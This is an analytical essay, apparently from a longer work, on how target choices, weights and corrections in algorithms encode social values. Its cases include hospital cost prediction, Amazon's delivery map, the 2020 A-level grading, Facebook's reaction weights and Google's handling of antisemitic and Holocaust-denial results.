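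To find that out, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, with the same method and again without race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They tested each model on patients it had not seen. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

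| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what its developers trained it to find, but the differences in performance are modest. The share of black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last.

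There was some reason to choose cost. Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, and an industry-wide evaluation assessed the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on some things, such as primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore the better target even for a hospital that cares only about money. A hospital that wants both to save money and to help the sickest patients has to weigh the second row against the third, and whatever standard it uses to do so supplements the aim.

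Doctors, who made the final decision for most patients, did little to correct the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, leaving the rest of the software unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

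Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro. New York's regulators told its owner, Optum, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study's claims, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. But cost remained a common prediction target. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate's finance committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He asked public programmes to pay only for tools whose developers state what they predict, so that nobody could sell a prediction of costs as a prediction of "health needs". Since then, federal requirements have narrowed. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) offers the executives who buy the software a checklist to use before a purchase and model clauses for the contract.

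Even need is a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra help. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will gain most, but a comatose patient on a ventilator has great needs and cannot use a care coordinator. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while another switched to ranking them by how much the care management programme would probably reduce that risk. After the switch, the second group had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months relative to the first, with similar effects across racial groups.

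The result is promising but not conclusive. The clinics and Waymark, the company that ran the programme, decided together which clinics would switch, and several of the researchers work for Waymark. The new target also has a gap, because patients who seldom get to a hospital have few visits for the programme to prevent, however much they would gain from it.

### How developers settle on a target

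For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about targets they had chosen for predictive models. Most had started from the data they already had, rather than from what would best measure their aim, and adjusted the target until it was good enough. They weighed how faithfully a target represented what they cared about, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost to collect, and whether it would work at another school or hospital.

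They tolerated flaws in what the target measured, especially when the stakes seemed low, but several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One required a score of at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because a single number can summarise performance, whereas judging what a target measures takes several kinds of evidence. This habit helps explain the appeal of medical bills as a target, since they are complete, precise and readily available.

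Precedent also shapes these choices. One interviewee had proposed judging university applicants by whether they would earn a college grade average above 3.0, because other teams had done so. Another had built an essay grader with a six-point scale and adopted the measure of accuracy that most of the literature used. The resulting model never gave a six, though no one had decided that excellent essays should be denied the top mark. Students noticed, and some rewrote the same essay dozens of times trying to get one. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study shows how such decisions come about but not how common they are.

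A biased target also changes which inputs a model should have. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding information can make a model worse when its target is only a stand-in, although developers often assume that more information helps. Suppose a model predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. A person's neighbourhood may predict arrest well, because police patrol some areas heavily, but reveal little about who commits crimes. Removing it would then make the model better at predicting crime, even though the model would become worse at predicting arrests. A developer who looks only at how well the model predicts arrests will keep it in.

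### Amazon's delivery map

Amazon's 2016 same-day delivery area looked much less like a measurement problem. Bloomberg mapped the service and found that black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live in a district that had it. In Boston, Amazon excluded Roxbury but served the areas on every side of it. Amazon cited two logistical factors, a district's distance from a warehouse and whether couriers could deliver there late enough in the evening. The other factor was how many residents belonged to Prime, Amazon's paid subscription.

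The number of Prime members may be an accurate measure of current demand. If Amazon wanted the service to make money in its first months, this number may not have differed systematically from what it was meant to measure. But membership costs money, so the measure favours richer districts. It also depends on what Amazon already offers, since people have less reason to join if their parcels come slowly. A company that opens the service only where it has many members will keep finding few members elsewhere.

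Amazon also chose the unit of its calculation. It drew its map by postal district, so Prime members in Roxbury waited longer for parcels than members across the district line who paid the same fee. The company could have counted orders from existing members, estimated how many people would join once the service arrived, or treated a city as a single area. Treating the city as a single area would probably have benefited Roxbury, at some cost to Amazon.

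Tene and Polonetsky say the calculation was based on "logistical factors and expected demand". Logistics is a weak explanation for a gap in the middle of a delivery area, so membership probably counted for more in Boston. Amazon did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed. If "expected demand" meant demand before the service arrived, the first calculation might even have missed a sound business case for extending the delivery area.

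### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the pandemic led the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to submit a grade for each student and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers tend to predict better grades than students achieve, so Ofqual did not simply accept their predictions. It estimated how many of each grade a school should get from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in previous exams. It then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

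Suppose a school's past results allowed a class of 20 two As, eight Bs, eight Cs and two Ds. The student ranked third would get a B, however good her work was and whatever her teacher had predicted. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophy paper named after the protesting students' slogan, points out that a student could not get the top grade at a school where nobody had earned it before.

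This method breaks down in small classes, because the results of three or four earlier students say little about the next three or four. Ofqual therefore made an exception:

- With five entries or fewer in a subject, the teachers' grades stood.
- Between five and 15, Ofqual blended the teachers' grades with the statistical estimate, and gave the teachers less weight as the number rose.
- Above 15, only the teachers' ranking counted.

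The rule makes statistical sense, but it favoured students in small classes, because teachers' grades were higher on average than the model's. Small classes are more common in private schools than in state schools. Across England, the model lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government abandoned the model and gave students their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

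Ofqual could have applied the model to every class, but then the grades in a class of four would have been close to random. It could have used the teachers' grades for everyone, as the government eventually did, but this raised grades across the country and left universities with more qualified applicants than they had planned for. It could also have kept the exception but lowered the small classes' grades by the average amount by which teachers overestimated. This would have removed most of the advantage, but it would have penalised small classes whose teachers had been accurate.

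Stinson blames the model rather than its data. The record of exam results was complete, and it was reasonable to use the past relationship between teachers' grades and exam results. The mistake was to tie each school's results so closely to its record that an individual's achievement hardly counted. This explains what happened to the talented student at a weak school, but not the small-class advantage, which came from the rule for when not to use the model.

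### Points for likes, comments and anger

Social media companies have to combine several targets. Their software predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it, share it or click on an emoji reaction. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(angry reaction) + …

The probabilities come from data, but people choose the weights. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and no chance of reacting angrily to it. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a post about politics and a 6% chance of reacting angrily to it. If a like is worth one point and an angry reaction is worth *w*, the photo scores 0.20 and the political post scores 0.05 + 0.06*w*. The political post ranks first whenever *w* is above 2.5.

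According to internal documents reported by The Washington Post in 2021, Facebook began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction as five likes, because reactions seemed to show more engagement. In January 2018 it changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported that a long comment could then be worth 30 likes. Facebook wanted people to talk to friends and family instead of watching videos passively, but its own researchers found that the new ranking also rewarded outrage. By 2019 they had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and abuse. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in April 2020, and to zero that September. The April 2020 change would have moved the photo in the example above ahead of the political post.

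The Post also reported that after the final cut users saw less misinformation and were no less active. If so, the high weight had not been adding much engagement. Stinson makes a similar point about YouTube, whose developers optimised recommendations for clicks and watch time. Before people complained that the site was leading viewers to extreme videos, engagement might have seemed a reasonable stand-in for satisfaction, but it still favoured advertising revenue more than the alternatives did.

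In an experiment published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement reflects what users value. In early 2023, they recruited several hundred Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: those ranked highest by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm, and the latest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users what they thought of the tweets. The engagement ranking showed more tweets that expressed anger or attacked political opponents. Users said that its political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those tweets to the political tweets in the chronological list. Across all topics, though, they slightly preferred the tweets picked by engagement.

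The researchers then worked out what a ranking based on users' stated preferences would have shown. It contained less anger and hostility, but it might also have reinforced echo chambers, since people rate tweets from their own side more highly. So a company still has to choose how to rank posts, even if it asks users directly. It can rank by what people click, by what they say they want, or by the time of posting, and each method gives more attention to a different set of authors.

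### Optimisation, target and model as policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that choices like these are policy, whether or not anyone meant to make policy. They write about American government agencies, which buy such systems much as they buy other goods, and trace the choices through the systems' design.

Mulligan and Bamberger's example for *optimisation* is a system that the US Department of Agriculture used to detect fraud in food stamps, which help poor families buy groceries. In 2002 the department barred several shops that served East African Muslims after the software flagged large purchases made minutes apart and bills for exact dollar amounts. A Seattle Times reporter found ordinary explanations: women from these communities often shopped together, families without cars bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the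 dollar instead of the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that choosing one model of fraud for everybody, instead of separate models for different groups, is a policy decision.

Tools that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime use re-arrest as their *target*, because nobody can observe every crime. Police watch some communities more closely, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there. Arrests therefore overstate the risk that black defendants pose. This measurement bias runs in the opposite direction from the hospital's, where spending understated black patients' needs.

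The choice of *model* matters in PredPol, which police departments used to predict where crimes would happen. Its designers borrowed a model from the study of earthquakes, in which a shock sets off aftershocks that become rarer with time and distance. Mulligan and Bamberger object that crime does not necessarily spread this way, and that people report some crimes less than others. They did not test PredPol's predictions, so their objections are a reason to test the model but do not show that it failed.

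The argument has also been extended to training data and default settings. Amazon's face-recognition service, for example, came with a default confidence threshold of 80%. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that, at that setting, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% for police work in its documentation.

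Mulligan and Bamberger use "policy" to mean a decision important enough that officials should have to give public reasons for it. An accidental choice can be policy in this sense without making an algorithm policy-directed.

Even so, they use the word too broadly. The food-stamp software accused honest shopkeepers, so a model that recognised their customers' habits would have served the department's own aim better. Correcting that mistake didn't require a public debate about values. They argue more convincingly about who could have noticed it. They cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 public agencies for information about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development, and most had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve, so they couldn't tell whether a result was a mistake or a policy.

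### Whether it matters that nobody meant it

Tene and Polonetsky answer that people see a difference in kind between deliberate, policy-directed design and cases where "bias slips into the code". The distinction has some merit. A company that never wanted an effect can often remove it without giving up anything it values, while one that wanted it has a reason to bring it back another way. The maker of the hospital software, which had not wanted the effect, began removing it within months. The designer's intention therefore helps a regulator predict what the company will do next, and it affects how much blame the company deserves.

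Stinson distinguishes who is responsible for a bias from where in the system it arises, two questions that this debate often confuses. In 2020 Toronto-area schools assigned online pupils to virtual classes in alphabetical order, then hired teachers too slowly to staff the last classes on time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The sorting rule caused them to bear the delay, whatever the administrators intended.

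Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Using the same software can go from negligent to reckless once a company has evidence of the harm, and the company can then no longer excuse that harm as unintended. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American hospitals spend less on black patients with equal needs, so developers who chose to predict cost before 2019 were arguably negligent. Those who kept doing so after reading the study knew the effects. Facebook likewise knew the effects of its weight on anger once its own staff had reported them.

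Designers can foresee an effect without aiming at it. Every target leaves some people worse off than another target would have, and a careful company will know who they are. If that knowledge were enough to make an algorithm policy-directed, careful companies would all have policy-directed algorithms and ignorant ones would have neutral ones. It is better to call an algorithm policy-directed only if its designers want the effect, and to ask separately whether the design involved a choice of values, since it can involve one without being policy-directed.

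### Three questions to ask of a design choice

A developer or auditor can tell when an engineering choice is also a choice of social values by asking what the alternative was, who would gain from it, and whether the algorithm's aim alone was enough to choose between the two.

The call-centre firm trained its model on supervisors' ratings. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that racial and gender bias affects such ratings, so the firm might consider another target, such as how often an employee solves a customer's problem on the first call. It can train a model on each target and compare their top 100 applicants. If 70 names appear on both lists, the choice of target determines who gets the other 30 interviews, and the firm can see whether the applicants who gain are older, less experienced or more often women. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health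 Care* describes a method for comparing possible targets before building the full system. The method's developers tried it on the hospital problem with records from only 1,024 patients.

To answer the last question, the firm needs evidence that comes from neither target, such as a customer survey or a second assessor who listens to calls without knowing who is speaking. If that evidence shows that one target tracks good work more closely for every group, the firm's aim is enough to decide between them, and the firm should use that target. If supervisors turn out to judge courtesy better and call records measure competence better, the aim is not enough. Someone at the firm then has to decide how much weight to give courtesy, and should record their name and reason with that weight.

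## Deciding whether to correct a result at all

A firm that has chosen its target carefully may still dislike what its software produces. Tene and Polonetsky advise leaving the result unchanged and responding to it separately. Most of their arguments had already come up in 2004, when people asked Google to change its results for a single word.

### The search for "Jew"

In March 2004, Google's first result for "Jew", out of more than 1.72 million, was Jew Watch, an antisemitic website (Jewish Journal, *Googling Anti-Semitism*, 2004). The site had usually ranked first since 2001, Snopes found, but few people had noticed. Google counted a link from one page to another as a kind of vote, and used the wording of the link to work out what the other page was about. Google explained the ranking by saying that Jewish organisations tend to write "Jewish", while "Jew" often occurs in antisemitic writing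 (Nunberg, *"Jew" in Wikipedia*, 2012).

Tene and Polonetsky assume that the ranking reflected what searchers clicked on, but accounts from the time describe a ranking based on links. The difference matters because anyone who searches can click on a result, but only people who publish web pages can link to one.

Google's spokesman, David Krane, told Jewish Journal that the company would not alter the ranking by hand unless a page broke the law. He also promised to alert the engineers, who might refine the algorithm and so change this result. Google therefore objected to editing one result, but not to changing the algorithm that produced all of them.

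Steven Weinstock, a New York property investor, organised a petition to remove the site and had received 118,316 replies by late April, according to JTA's *Google flap shows Web challenge*. Senator Charles Schumer and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, also pressed Google to act. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes how Google kept the ranking and placed a notice in the advertising space above the first result. The notice linked to an explanation and an apology, in which Google said that neither the "beliefs and preferences" of its staff nor public opinion affected its results.

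Although Google did not edit the result, other people changed the ranking. Daniel Sieradski, who edited a blog called Jewschool, asked website owners to link the word "Jew" to Wikipedia's article, and the article reached first place within weeks. Neo-Nazi sites organised links to Jew Watch. Jew Watch's hosting company apparently took the site offline for nearly a week, and several people told JTA that this had also lowered its position. Google's decision not to intervene left the order to whichever group could organise more links.

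In *The Google Dilemma*, Grimmelmann (2009) rejects the contrast between "automatic" results and somebody's beliefs, since Google's programmers had chosen the criteria and could have chosen others. He does not say that Google was wrong to keep the ranking. Google had refused a public petition to remove Jew Watch, but he points out that it removed the site from its German results, where the law required it. A line at the bottom of the German page told users that Google had removed three results for legal reasons.

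### From a notice to a new ranking

In 2007 Google changed its algorithm to weaken "Googlebombs", campaigns like Sieradski's. Its engineers said that more and more people were mistaking the results for Google's own opinion. They preferred an automatic fix to editing the results of each search because it could handle many cases, in many languages, at once.

The next test came in December 2016, when the first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, an American neo-Nazi site, that offered ten reasons why it had not. In 2004, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been appalled by the results but had called imposing his own view on them "a bad technology practice". Roberts (2016) reported in *A Top Google Result for the Holocaust Is Now a White Supremacist Site* that a Google spokesperson first suggested the company would not intervene. Eight days later, Google announced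 a general change to favour "high quality, credible content", Roberts (2016) reported in *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum moved into first place.

In the first few days after the change, Stormfront sometimes returned to the top. It then dropped to the second page, but by 27 December it was back on the first page below the museum, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged of denial sites*. Outsiders were again affecting the order. A search specialist had built a new website to compete with the deniers, according to Search Engine Land's *Official*, and news stories about the affair also displaced the Stormfront page.

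Google announced a larger change on 25 April 2017 (Calfas, 2017, *Google Is Changing Its Search Algorithm to Combat Fake News*). It estimated that about 0.25% of daily searches were returning offensive or clearly misleading material. It gave the people who evaluate its results new examples of poor pages and adjusted the ranking to favour authoritative ones. The evaluators' ratings help Google judge whether a change to the algorithm is an improvement, but they do not set the position of any particular page. The Outline reported that, in a test around that time, "was the Holocaust fake" still returned three denial pages in Google's top ten results and six in Bing's.

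Tene and Polonetsky's article appeared six months after this announcement, but it presents the choice Google made in 2004 as the company's usual practice. Whether the new ranking counts as policy-directed depends on the reason for it. Google gave two: the offensive pages were "not what people are looking for", and it wanted to stop them from spreading. The first concerns relevance, and the second is a social policy.

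The aim of search supports part of the change. Somebody who asks whether an event happened usually wants a correct answer, so a museum's account serves them better than a false one. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land articles, argued that the denial page was still relevant, at least to people who wanted to know what deniers say so they could answer them. He objected only to its ranking first. A search for the word "Jew" is harder to judge, because the person has not asked a question that a page could answer correctly.

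### Does correction hide the problem?

Tene and Polonetsky argue that if Google suppressed hateful results, the hatred would remain but the public would no longer see it. They compare this to the film *Shallow Hal*, whose hero is hypnotized into seeing women's inner beauty as physical beauty and so remains preoccupied with looks. They would rather change laws and attitudes than hide the evidence that these need changing.

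The history of the search gives this argument some support, because Jew Watch's position started a public debate. But the site had been at or near the top for about three years before that, and most people who saw it were presumably not looking for evidence of a social problem. According to Sullivan, people typed "did the Holocaust happen" only about 300 times a day, compared with about 15,000 for "holocaust". People who would have objected rarely made the search. Only one journalist or auditor has to see the uncorrected ranking to expose the problem, and a company can arrange that without showing it to every child who types the word.

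The argument is weaker still for decisions about people. An uncorrected hospital score shows the effects of unequal treatment and also denies some sick patients a place in a care programme. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes this point about university admissions. If some applicants went to much worse schools, a college that judges everyone by the same grades and test scores passes that inequality on.

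Tene and Polonetsky still allow managers to remedy a computed result by departing from it, as Amazon did when it agreed to serve Roxbury. Keeping the calculation separate from the managers' decision has the advantage of leaving a record of what the calculation recommended and how far managers departed from it. But a search engine cannot separate the two, because the ranking is what it delivers. If it leaves the order unchanged, it can only add something around the results, such as a notice.

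Some critics who want much larger reforms share the worry about concealment. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, calls fairness fixes in hiring software "a bandage for a bandage". Employers buy the software because they do not know how to choose good staff, and suppliers advertise that it has passed a bias audit, although no independent party has checked whether it predicts performance. Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small corrections really delay deeper reform.

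### Who made the company a judge?

Tene and Polonetsky also object that companies are undemocratic, exist to make a profit, and often have no procedure for settling moral questions. They cite the European Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on the "right to be forgotten", which left Google to weigh privacy against free expression with little legal guidance. Ynetnews reported that the head of Google Israel took a similar view of hate sites, saying that it was for "governments and courts to decide" what was proper.

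Google remains partly responsible for a result it leaves alone. No search engine can rank pages by relevance alone, so Google was already deciding what counted when it chose to rely on links. It can reasonably say that it didn't choose Jew Watch, but its decision to rely on links contributed to the site's ranking. Setting a general rule is still different from deciding what happens to one page. Outsiders can examine a rule across many searches, including some where the people who wrote it would dislike the outcome, whereas an engineer who moves one page by hand can act on a grudge. This supports Google's preference for general fixes, provided that it explains the rule, but in 2016 it would not say how it identified an authoritative site.

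Narayanan agrees that companies should not settle such questions alone, but does not conclude that they should leave the results untouched. He argues that Amazon's method was unjust because it reproduced past racial inequalities in the delivery map. Democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections, should decide how much of that history Amazon has to repair. Researchers can define fairness in a way that justifies almost any answer, so a definition cannot replace public agreement. But a company cannot wait for that agreement. Amazon had to deliver somewhere in the meantime, and its map would have favoured some people with or without a correction.

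### One country's values, and another owner's

A correction made in California may reach users in countries with very different views on religion, family and politics. Tene and Polonetsky call this a form of colonialism. But Google's uncorrected results also reflect a particular legal tradition. American law protects most hate speech from government restriction, while German law forbids some of it, so listing Jew Watch everywhere would have applied the American rule in Germany.

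Following each country's law is not a complete answer either. In 2008 an image search for "tiananmen" on Google's American site showed the man who stood in front of a line of tanks in 1989. The Chinese site mostly showed the gate that gives the square its name, with a notice that Google had left out some results under local rules. Grimmelmann, who compares the two sites, thinks many people would accept Germany's law and object to China's. He adds that some Chinese users might regard the American results as an enormous Googlebomb, because Westerners got online first and supplied most of the links.

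A company can sometimes leave the choice to the user. When searches such as "beautiful women" returned mostly white faces, Google kept the original results and added buttons for other ethnic groups. Tene and Polonetsky approve of this. But people rarely use a control unless they already think they need it, and some people affected by an algorithm, such as rejected job applicants, have no controls to use.

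Tene and Polonetsky warn liberal critics that if they ask companies to edit results for good causes, governments and companies with other aims will do the same. In North Carolina, large companies opposed a law restricting which public toilets transgender people could use. The owners of the retailer Hobby Lobby, by contrast, won the right to run their business in line with their religious objection to contraception.

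This warning is a good reason to judge any proposed power by what an opponent could do with it. But it gives little reason to expect restraint to work, because other owners can edit their results whether or not Google does. In 2002, two years before it refused to intervene against Jew Watch, Google apparently demoted Search King, an Oklahoma company whose clients linked to one another to raise their rankings. Few users would want such link-trading to succeed, but the case shows that Google already had the power to demote sites.

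Correction may also send some users to other search engines. *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines* (Williams and Carley, 2025) examined 1,218 comments from 4chan's far-right "Politically Incorrect" board that compared at least three search engines. Yandex, a Russian engine, ranked best in 322 comments, more than any other, and Google ranked worst in 298. Some users treated links to fact-checkers as a sign of a bad engine. A language model did the counting, and the comments come from people with extreme views who already like to compare search engines, so the counts do not show how many ordinary users leave because of a correction.

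### The researchers' record

Edited results can mislead researchers who use them as evidence about society. If Google had quietly moved Jew Watch to the tenth page, a historian might have concluded that antisemites had stopped linking to it. Tene and Polonetsky worry that nobody could later separate real patterns from what engineers had added.

The link campaigns of 2004 and the news stories of 2016 show that search results were never a clean record. A company can keep a more useful record by storing the original score or ranking beside the corrected one, with the date and version of each change. This takes little effort if the correction only alters the display.

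Storing the uncorrected ranking doesn't solve the whole problem, because people respond to what they see. Once the museum is first, it gets more clicks and perhaps more links, so the stored ranking no longer shows what would have happened without the correction. A company could keep showing the old results to a small random group of users to find out. That may be acceptable for a news feed, but much harder to justify for a hospital that knows its old scores miss sick patients.

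### Broward County and the comparison with people

Tene and Polonetsky want critics to compare algorithms with real human decisions rather than with an ideal. Their example is Broward County, a large school district in Florida, which relied on teachers and parents to nominate children for gifted classes until it began testing every child. They write that this eliminated the gap between white children and their black and Hispanic classmates, so the algorithm had been fairer than people.

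The figures in the cited New York Times column do not support the word "eliminated". The share of children whom the district identified as gifted rose from 1% to 3% among black children, from 2% to 6% among Hispanic children, and from 6% to 8% among white children. White children had been six times as likely as black children to be in the programme, and were still nearly three times as likely afterwards.

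The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a procedure that involved several deliberate choices. The district picked a nonverbal test, which does not depend on a child's English, and psychologists then gave an IQ test to the children who did well. Most children needed an IQ of 130 to qualify, but those from low-income families or still learning English needed only 116. The district already had the lower threshold before it began universal testing, so the increase came from testing everybody. The threshold still helped determine how many poor children could benefit.

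The district also had to decide to pay for all this, and when it suspended universal screening to save money after the recession, the old disparities returned. By Tene and Polonetsky's definitions, Broward combined a computed score with a policy about whom to test and another about whom to admit. The case is good evidence that a consistent test can find talented children whom adults overlook, but it gives no support for leaving results uncorrected, because the district got a better procedure by intervening in the old one.

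Courts in the same county used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green recounts a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that, among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, black people were 1.9 times as likely as white people to have been wrongly labelled high risk. One successful test in the schools is therefore weak evidence of how a different tool would treat people in the courts.

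Comparisons with judges show the same difficulty. Narayanan reports a simulation by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which following a prediction program would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more defendants, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It would also have reduced racial disparities. But when judges in Kentucky received risk scores, white defendants benefited more than black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas. The fair comparison is therefore between people without the software and people using it.

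An employer should perhaps buy an algorithm that is fairer than the recruiters it replaces. But that comparison doesn't settle whether to correct the algorithm's results, since a corrected version might be fairer still.

### The exception for shared norms

Tene and Polonetsky argue that algorithms should "encode the law and widely accepted social values and norms". They sort discrimination into three classes: what the law forbids, what is legal but clearly indefensible, and what remains unsettled, such as charging different customers different prices. They want companies to correct results in the first two classes but doubt that anyone should require them to in the third.

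The law is the easiest part, since legislatures and courts have procedures for deciding what it is. For the second class, someone has to decide whether a norm is widely accepted, and Tene and Polonetsky don't say who. Their examples show how hard this is. They describe companies that cut back investment in North Carolina over its treatment of gay and transgender people as opposing something indefensible, but earlier in the article they use the dispute over the same state's law to show that company leaders may be out of step with the public. Google's ban on payday loan advertisements seemed to them to have broad support, but they quote a lenders' association that called it a loss for families who needed credit.

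Tene and Polonetsky are also reluctant to use the exception where they are most certain of their moral judgment. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned mainly black women with natural hair. They call the belief behind this result morally reprehensible, but advise Google not to adjust for it because not everybody may share a Silicon Valley firm's morals. Open hatred of Jews is at least as widely condemned as that belief, so the exception, if it means what it appears to mean, would have allowed Google to demote Jew Watch in 2004.

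No body is obviously the right one to certify a consensus. Polls measure what most people think, which may go against the minority a rule should protect. A company's ethics board, which Tene and Polonetsky recommend for other purposes, can consider arguments but answers to the company. A legislature has more authority but may take years. A company that relies on the exception can at least write down which norm it is applying, what evidence it has that people share it, and who outside the company has agreed. It should also separate norms from facts, because a factual conclusion, such as Google's that the Holocaust happened, does not require a moral consensus.

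### Do uncorrected results change beliefs?

Much of the case for leaving results alone rests on the idea that they reflect society. Tene and Polonetsky call Google's searches a mirror of users' and publishers' biases, though they concede that the results might also amplify those biases. Several experiments have tested this.

In 2022 the psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main languages of 52 countries. More men appeared in the results for more unequal countries. They then ran experiments with 395 participants, using little-known occupations such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a cutter of gems). Participants tended to assume that the workers were men. They then saw sets of faces with the same balance of men and women as the search results from either a more equal or a less equal country. Those who saw the male-dominated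 sets kept their assumption, while those who saw the balanced sets dropped it and were more likely to choose a woman for the job.

The occupations were deliberately obscure, so participants had little other knowledge to rely on. People who have met many nurses may be harder to influence. In an earlier study (2015), Matthew Kay and colleagues altered the share of women in image results for familiar occupations, which slightly shifted participants' estimates of the real share. Participants also rated results more highly when the results matched the stereotype, so a company that measures quality by satisfaction may find that a correction appears to make its results worse.

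Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) studied 3,495 social categories, such as "banker", in more than a million online images and billions of words, and found stronger gender associations in the images than in the text. They also asked about 450 Americans to look up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images held more gender-biased beliefs afterwards than those who searched for text. In a study published in 2025, the team found that women looked younger than men across occupations in about 1.4 million online images and videos, although American census data showed no systematic age difference at work. In an experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened the false belief that women in those jobs are younger than men, and affected whom participants preferred to hire.

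This is strong evidence against the idea that search results simply mirror society. The pictures misrepresented the workforce, and the judgements of people who saw them shifted towards the misrepresentation. But the experiments measured survey answers and hypothetical hiring choices soon after a search, not real appointments. They also do not establish what Google should show instead. Google could match the current share of women in an occupation or show equal numbers of women and men, and people who agree that the present pictures are wrong may still disagree about which to choose.

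### Is a notice enough?

Google's 2004 notice warned readers but left the ranking unchanged. In 2017, Robert Epstein and colleagues published an experiment that tested a similar remedy. They gave 3,600 people from 39 countries a mock search engine with results about an election, ranked to favour one candidate. Without a warning, support for the favoured candidate rose by 39%. With a warning that the ranking was biased, it rose by 22.1%, and with a more detailed warning, by 13.8%. The effect disappeared only when the researchers alternated pages favouring each candidate.

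The rankings were much more one-sided than most real ones, and participants knew little about the candidates. A warning about election bias also differs from an explanation of why a hate site comes first. Still, the finding is evidence against treating a notice as a full substitute for changing the order. A notice keeps the original search results visible, as Tene and Polonetsky want, but those results still have some influence.

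### Does deliberate re-ranking change attitudes?

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested correction more directly in a study of social media feeds, published in *Science* in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded, without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and showed more of them to others.

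After ten days, participants who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party, on a 0-to-100 scale, than a comparison group whose feeds had not changed in this way, and those who saw more felt over two points colder. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. Two points is small for one person, but the researchers estimate that American attitudes take about three years to move that far. The study covered only people who used X in a desktop browser and agreed to take part, and it cannot show whether the change would last.

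The experiment supports both sides of the argument about correction. A platform can reduce hostility by re-ranking posts without deleting any, but it can also increase hostility by reversing one instruction in the same tool. Tene and Polonetsky fear that an owner with other aims might do the latter.

In a larger experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one or the other for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, and became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress. Users who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led people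 to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards.

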